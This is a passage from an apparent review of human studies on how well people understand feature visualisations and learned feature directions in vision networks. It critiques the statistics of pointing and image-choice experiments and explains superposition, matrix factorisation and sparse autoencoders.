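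The locality measure ignores position, so ten scattered pixels count as much as ten in one clump. Colin and colleagues therefore also measured how well the heatmaps compress, since clumps compress better than scattered dots. Compressibility correlated significantly only with agreement. A more serious problem is that locality is calculated from the same kind of heatmap that participants study and that determines whether their clicks are right. A concentrated heatmap is a clearer hint, so the correlation with locality might reflect the hints more than the features.

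In the 2023 comparison, units that responded at one clear spot were no easier for people than other units. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the new result. The 2023 comparison was between individual units, in a task where people didn't have to locate anything, while the new one is between the averages of six networks, in tasks where a small, marked region helps.

Six networks are very few for any such analysis. With six data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to reach significance. Colin and colleagues found no significant link between interpretability and performance on three vision tasks, and infer that more capable networks don't have to be harder to understand. But one of the correlations, between plausibility and accuracy at dividing a picture into labelled regions, was −0.77. The data can't rule out a strong trade-off. (The paper calls its figures rank correlations,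 but the one between pointing and ImageNet accuracy matches an ordinary correlation calculated from the published scores.)

The other significant predictor was coarse-grained alignment, which is how closely a network's measure of similarity matches people's judgements when the objects are very different, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass. It had a correlation of 0.84 with the pointing score. Alignment on fine distinctions, such as between species of butterfly, had no significant correlation with the score. In the abstract on their institute's website, Colin and colleagues claim that locality and coarse-grained alignment can close the gap between foundation models and supervised networks. In the paper itself they say only that these might, which fits the evidence better.

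Comparing a network with a modified version of itself is a better test than comparing six different networks. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) used the pointing task to compare DINOv2 with an aligned version, which other researchers had trained further on people's judgements of which images look alike. The comparison also included DINOv3, and 119 participants remained after exclusions. The median score was 71.2% for the original DINOv2 and 86.8% for the aligned version, but the aligned version's ImageNet accuracy fell from 84% to 77%.

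The extra training used fine-grained judgements, even though alignment with such judgements did not predict interpretability across the six networks. The training may have improved the results by also changing where features were active. In the examples that the researchers inspected, the aligned features covered smaller regions and depended less on the surrounding scene. This supports the importance of locality, but baselines are again a concern. If the aligned features lie on the main object more often, people could point to them more accurately without understanding them any better.

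### The visualisation's own contribution

Every participant in these experiments saw a feature visualisation, but always with nine photographs and nine heatmaps, which could account entirely for a score of 86%. The occlusion task gives some reason to suspect this, because replacing some of its photographs with synthetic images did not raise scores. But the method and task were different, so this explanation still has to be tested directly.

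The scoring of descriptions may even penalise a visualisation that works. The clearest case for feature visualisation is the curve detector whose top photographs show many clocks, while its visualisation shows only a curve. Someone who trusted the visualisation and wrote "curve" might well score lower than someone who trusted the photographs and wrote "clock", because plausibility depends on how well the words fit squares cut from the photographs. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that similarity to photographs is only a stand-in, since they have no reliable way to check a written description against the network itself. A study could give the descriptions to other people and test whether they can predict the feature's activation in new images.

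Pointing uses a new image in which the feature is already active. It tests whether people can locate the feature, not whether they can predict which photographs will activate it or how strongly. People can also click in the right place without knowing exactly what activates the feature. Someone who clicks on a dog's eye because they believe the feature responds to the whole face will score as well as someone who knows that it responds to the eye.

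The study is also limited to the last layers of six vision transformers, whereas most of the evidence on feature visualisations comes from units throughout InceptionV1 and other convolutional networks. The pointing task would also work for convolutional units, because each has a value at every position in its grid.

A direct test would need four groups of participants, all asked to point to the same features. The first would see the full explanation, the second the photographs and heatmaps without the visualisation, the third only the visualisation, and the fourth no explanation, just the new photograph. Comparing the first two groups would show what the visualisation adds to natural examples, and comparing the last two would show how much it helps on its own. With about 40 people per group and the $2.95 that Colin and colleagues paid each participant, payments for one network would total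 less than $500, although detecting a difference of a few points would take larger groups.

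## Single units compared with learned feature directions

Most experiments on feature visualisation asked people about single units, which may be the wrong thing to visualise. If a unit responds to several unrelated things, people have no single pattern to look for in its reference images. A *feature direction*, a weighted combination of units, might represent just one thing. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared units with directions using the image-choice task. In the 2026 revision, people scored four to nine percentage points higher with directions than with units. All the reference images were photographs, so the result doesn't show that synthetic images of directions help.

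### How one unit comes to respond to several things

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes polysemantic units in CLIP, which respond to many unrelated objects, such as mobile phones and rulers. The usual explanation is *superposition*, meaning that the network represents more kinds of content than it has units. Each kind has its own pattern of activity across several units, and the patterns overlap.

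Suppose a layer has only two units but has to represent cats, cars and horses, the three examples Klindt and colleagues use to illustrate the idea.

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | 0.8 × unit 1 + 0.6 × unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Car | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Horse | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The natural examples for unit 1 will mix cats and cars, and those for unit 2 will mix horses and cars. Neither unit represents cars on its own, but the weighted sum in the last column, which is a feature direction, is highest for the car. Because the units overlap, a photograph with a faint cat (4 on unit 1) and a faint horse (3 on unit 2) produces exactly the same activations as a car. This causes few errors if cats and horses seldom appear together.

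A synthetic image of unit 1 has to represent both cats and cars. According to *SPADE* (2023), different concepts overlap in the visualisations of polysemantic units, which makes them hard to interpret. A visualisation can also leave out a concept. *SPADE* gives the example of a small network whose output unit responds to points in either a large circle or a smaller one. Ordinary feature visualisation always ended up near the centre of the large circle and did not reveal the smaller one.

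Natural examples should be less confusing, because the cat and the car usually appear in separate photographs and a viewer can see that there are two groups. Polysemantic units might therefore explain part of the gap in scores between synthetic and natural references, as well as low scores with both.

### How algorithms find directions

*Non-negative matrix factorisation* starts from a table $A$ with a row for each photograph and a column for each unit. It looks for two smaller tables, $Z$ and $D$, that contain no negative numbers and together come close to reproducing $A$:

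$$\min_{Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0} \lVert A - ZD^{\top} \rVert_F .$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared errors. Each column of $D$ is a direction, written as the contribution of each unit. Each row of $Z$ gives the strength of every direction in one photograph. In the example, the directions for cats, cars and horses are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The row for the car photograph is (0, 5, 0), because 5 × (0.8, 0.6) gives the activations 4 and 3.

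A row of (4, 0, 3), meaning some cat and some horse, would reproduce the car's activations equally well, so both rows have the same reconstruction error. Factorisation tends to produce tables with many zeros, but its objective doesn't explicitly reward them.

A *sparse autoencoder* does. It is a small network that turns a layer's activations $a$ into a list $z$, usually much longer than the number of units, and then tries to rebuild $a$ from it:

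$$z = \max\big(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}(a-b) + c\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions. Training adjusts the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the constants $b$ and $c$ to minimise

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the entries in $z$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. For the car, the list (0, 5, 0) has a sum of 5 and the list (4, 0, 3) has a sum of 7, so the penalty favours the single direction for cars. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries.

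Gorton found that sparse autoencoders can split some polysemantic units in the early layers of InceptionV1 into features with more uniform content. But the autoencoders aren't trained to find features that people can recognise. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that having many features, only a few of them active at once, and nearly perpendicular directions may be necessary for people to understand the features, but isn't sufficient. Studies with human participants are therefore needed to test whether people understand the directions.

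### Directions in the image-choice task

Colin and colleagues took 80 units from each of two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, spread over 43 layers of ResNet50 and 11 of VGG16. For each unit, they found ten directions with non-negative matrix factorisation and kept the one that was active most often. They didn't choose at random because some of the ten would probably capture only noise. Choosing the direction most important to the network would have unfairly favoured directions, because the units weren't chosen by importance. They preferred factorisation to a sparse autoencoder because it is more stable and can't produce negative directions, which don't exist when activations are never negative.

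Each participant saw either units or directions and completed 40 trials. Each trial showed nine strongly activating photographs, nine contrasting ones and two query images. For a unit, the strongly activating photographs were chosen at random from the 150 images in ImageNet's validation set that activated it most. The researchers recruited 481 people on Prolific and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed at least five of nine practice trials and four of five catch trials and finished in a normal time.

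Experiment I followed the usual format. The researchers found that people could solve some of its trials by object category alone, such as one in which they only had to rule out monkeys. For Experiment II, the researchers therefore picked contrasting photographs with the same ImageNet labels as the strongly activating ones. Where there were too few, they added photographs from related categories, which they found using WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Experiment III applied the same control to VGG16.

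| Experiment | Network | Category control | Units | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | no | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% |
| II | ResNet50 | yes | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% |
| III | VGG16 | yes | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% |

The ranges are 95% intervals, and all three differences are statistically significant. The gap for ResNet50 grew when the researchers added the control, so guessing from categories is unlikely to explain the advantage of directions. (They checked the new trials by eye and believe that the control only partly worked.)

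The ranges are about as wide as they would be if every answer were independent, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of units. If the gap between a unit and its direction had a standard deviation of 15 points across units, the interval for the VGG16 difference would widen from about ±2 to ±4 points. With an average difference of 4.4 points, that interval would only just exclude zero. Experiments I and II also started from the same 80 units, so their agreement is only weak evidence about other units.

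Elimination remains a problem too. The same group later introduced a control for it, but nobody has run that control on directions. If the contrasting photographs for directions look more alike than those for units, elimination would be easier for directions and would inflate their advantage.

A direction may also be easier to understand because it accounts for only part of a unit's behaviour. In the example with two units, someone who understands the direction for cars still can't predict how unit 1 responds to cats. Explaining the whole unit would take several directions, and the experiments tested only one of the ten for each unit.

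### Depth and the choice of network

Colin and colleagues found that accuracy for directions rose with layer depth, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For units, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers conclude that the advantage of directions grows with depth, which would make sense if later layers had to fit in more kinds of content.

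However, a significant correlation for directions and a non-significant one for units don't show that the two correlations differ. A rough comparison that treats the two sets of scores as independent gives p-values of about 0.09 for ResNet50 and 0.34 for VGG16. Correlating depth with the difference in score between each unit and its own direction would be a better test.

People scored about the same on VGG16 and ResNet50 when tested with units, but 3.6 points higher on ResNet50 when tested with directions. Zimmermann and colleagues' automated measure, which scores units, had put VGG16 slightly ahead, at 89.3% against 87.4%. Colin and colleagues reasonably warn that a ranking of networks may depend on whether it uses units or directions. But their own ranking is uncertain, because a difference of 3.6 points between two samples of 80 units could easily be due to which units they drew.

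Colin and colleagues suggest that superposition makes ResNet50 seem less understandable than it is. Its directions combine more units on average than VGG16's, scoring 0.40 against 0.45 on the Hoyer measure, where 1 means that a direction is a single unit. The revised paper takes this as evidence of greater superposition. The abstract they list for the journal version calls ResNet50 only "potentially more superposed", which is safer, because a network can spread each kind of content over many units even when it has enough units to give each kind its own.

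### Whether the network uses the directions

A direction could be easy to recognise and have no effect on the network's output. To check this, Colin and colleagues estimated how much each unit and direction contributes to a category score $f(x)$. They multiplied its activation $v$ by the rate at which the score changes with that activation:

$$\mathrm{GI}(x, v) = v \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial v}.$$

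The researchers estimated importance using the 300 photographs that activated each unit or direction most. In ResNet50, the average difference between a direction and its unit was 0.0002, which was not significant (p = 0.36). In VGG16, directions contributed slightly more, by 0.002 (p = 0.001). People did better with directions, and this doesn't seem to be because the directions were clear but irrelevant to the network's answers. However, the method only estimates importance from a slope. Removing a direction and checking whether the network's answers change would give stronger evidence.

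Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of test on AlexNet, an older convolutional network, in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*. Their directions were *principal components*, the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance units. In one late layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variation in activations, while it would take 2,782 units to account for the same share. Principal components can't undo superposition completely, since there are never more of them than units.

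### Predictions, judgements and ratings

In the studies discussed here, only Colin and colleagues asked people to predict responses for both units and directions. Results from other studies also favour directions, but those studies used easier tasks than prediction.

Dey and colleagues showed 22 people two series of images for each unit or principal component, one in order along the direction and the other with the same images shuffled. In every layer, people picked the ordered series more often, on average, for principal components than for units. A forced choice with a right answer is better than a rating, but this one only shows that people can see a gradual change, not that they can predict the activation of a new image.

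For each layer, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) mixed single units with directions from a sparse autoencoder and drew 640 at random. The researchers rated each one as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing whether it was a unit or a direction. Sixteen people with no expertise in the field also gave ratings. Both groups rated directions higher than units in every layer. The blind design guards against favouritism, but, as with any rating of this kind, a pattern that looks clear to a rater may not be what activates the unit or direction.

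In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, 71 people judged which of two sets of images was more uniform, and they agreed with an automated similarity score 79% of the time. The paper then relied on that score to compare units with directions. Klindt and colleagues also used an automated score and found that directions built from the lower-scoring half of a layer's units scored as well as those built from the upper half, though no participants checked this result. The result fits superposition, because units that look meaningless individually seem to carry recognisable content together.

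Chiaburu and colleagues came closer to a prediction test for sparse autoencoders. They asked about 20 people to predict how strongly patches of photographs would activate two features, but included no units for comparison. They also found that established automated measures of interpretability did not correlate with one another or with a new measure in which a language model makes the predictions. Choosing an autoencoder by one such measure therefore does not guarantee that people will understand its directions.

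Nearly all these comparisons are based on the strongest activations. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues criticise crowdsourced evaluations of units and directions for this and consider the results unreliable. People's scores on units fell sharply when the query images were less extreme, and the same may be true of directions.

### Synthetic images of directions

The algorithm for visualising a unit also works for a direction. It maximises a weighted sum of activations instead of a single one:

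$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \sum_u d_u\, a_u(x),$$

where $d_u$ is the weight of unit $u$. A related method appears in Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*. They optimised images to reproduce points along directions in the first two layers of InceptionV1. With one algorithm, the images showed all seven properties the researchers had expected, such as the angle of an edge or a contrast between orange and blue. Only the researchers judged the images, and they acknowledge that people tend to see what they expect.

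None of the human studies discussed here used the occlusion task to compare synthetic and natural references for learned directions. Participants in the pointing task saw synthetic images of directions, but always together with photographs and heatmaps. Unless such a comparison exists elsewhere, nobody knows whether synthetic images of directions improve people's predictions, or whether they help more than photographs do.

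To catch up with photographs, synthetic images would have to gain more than photographs do when learned feature directions replace single units. The best argument that they would is that each synthetic image would need to show only one kind of content, so nothing would overlap or be left out. But natural examples also become more uniform, and the gain of four to nine points was measured with photographs alone.

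Two earlier results make this doubtful. In the original image-choice experiment, people did better with photographs even on the nine hand-picked units. Geirhos and colleagues tested visualisations of output units, each of which stands for a single category, and found that the visualisations activated earlier layers quite differently from photographs of that category. A unit with one clear meaning can evidently have a visualisation that is a poor guide to photographs, and the same could be true of a direction. However, accuracy in the occlusion task varied far more between units than between types of reference, so a better choice of what to explain might matter more than the choice of images.

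An experiment could settle this by giving people the occlusion task with either units or directions, and with either synthetic or natural references. If polysemantic units make feature visualisations less helpful, switching from units to directions should raise scores more with synthetic references than with natural ones. If scores varied as much as in the original occlusion study, about 200 people in each of the four conditions would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the two increases. Two more groups would do the task without references to provide baselines.
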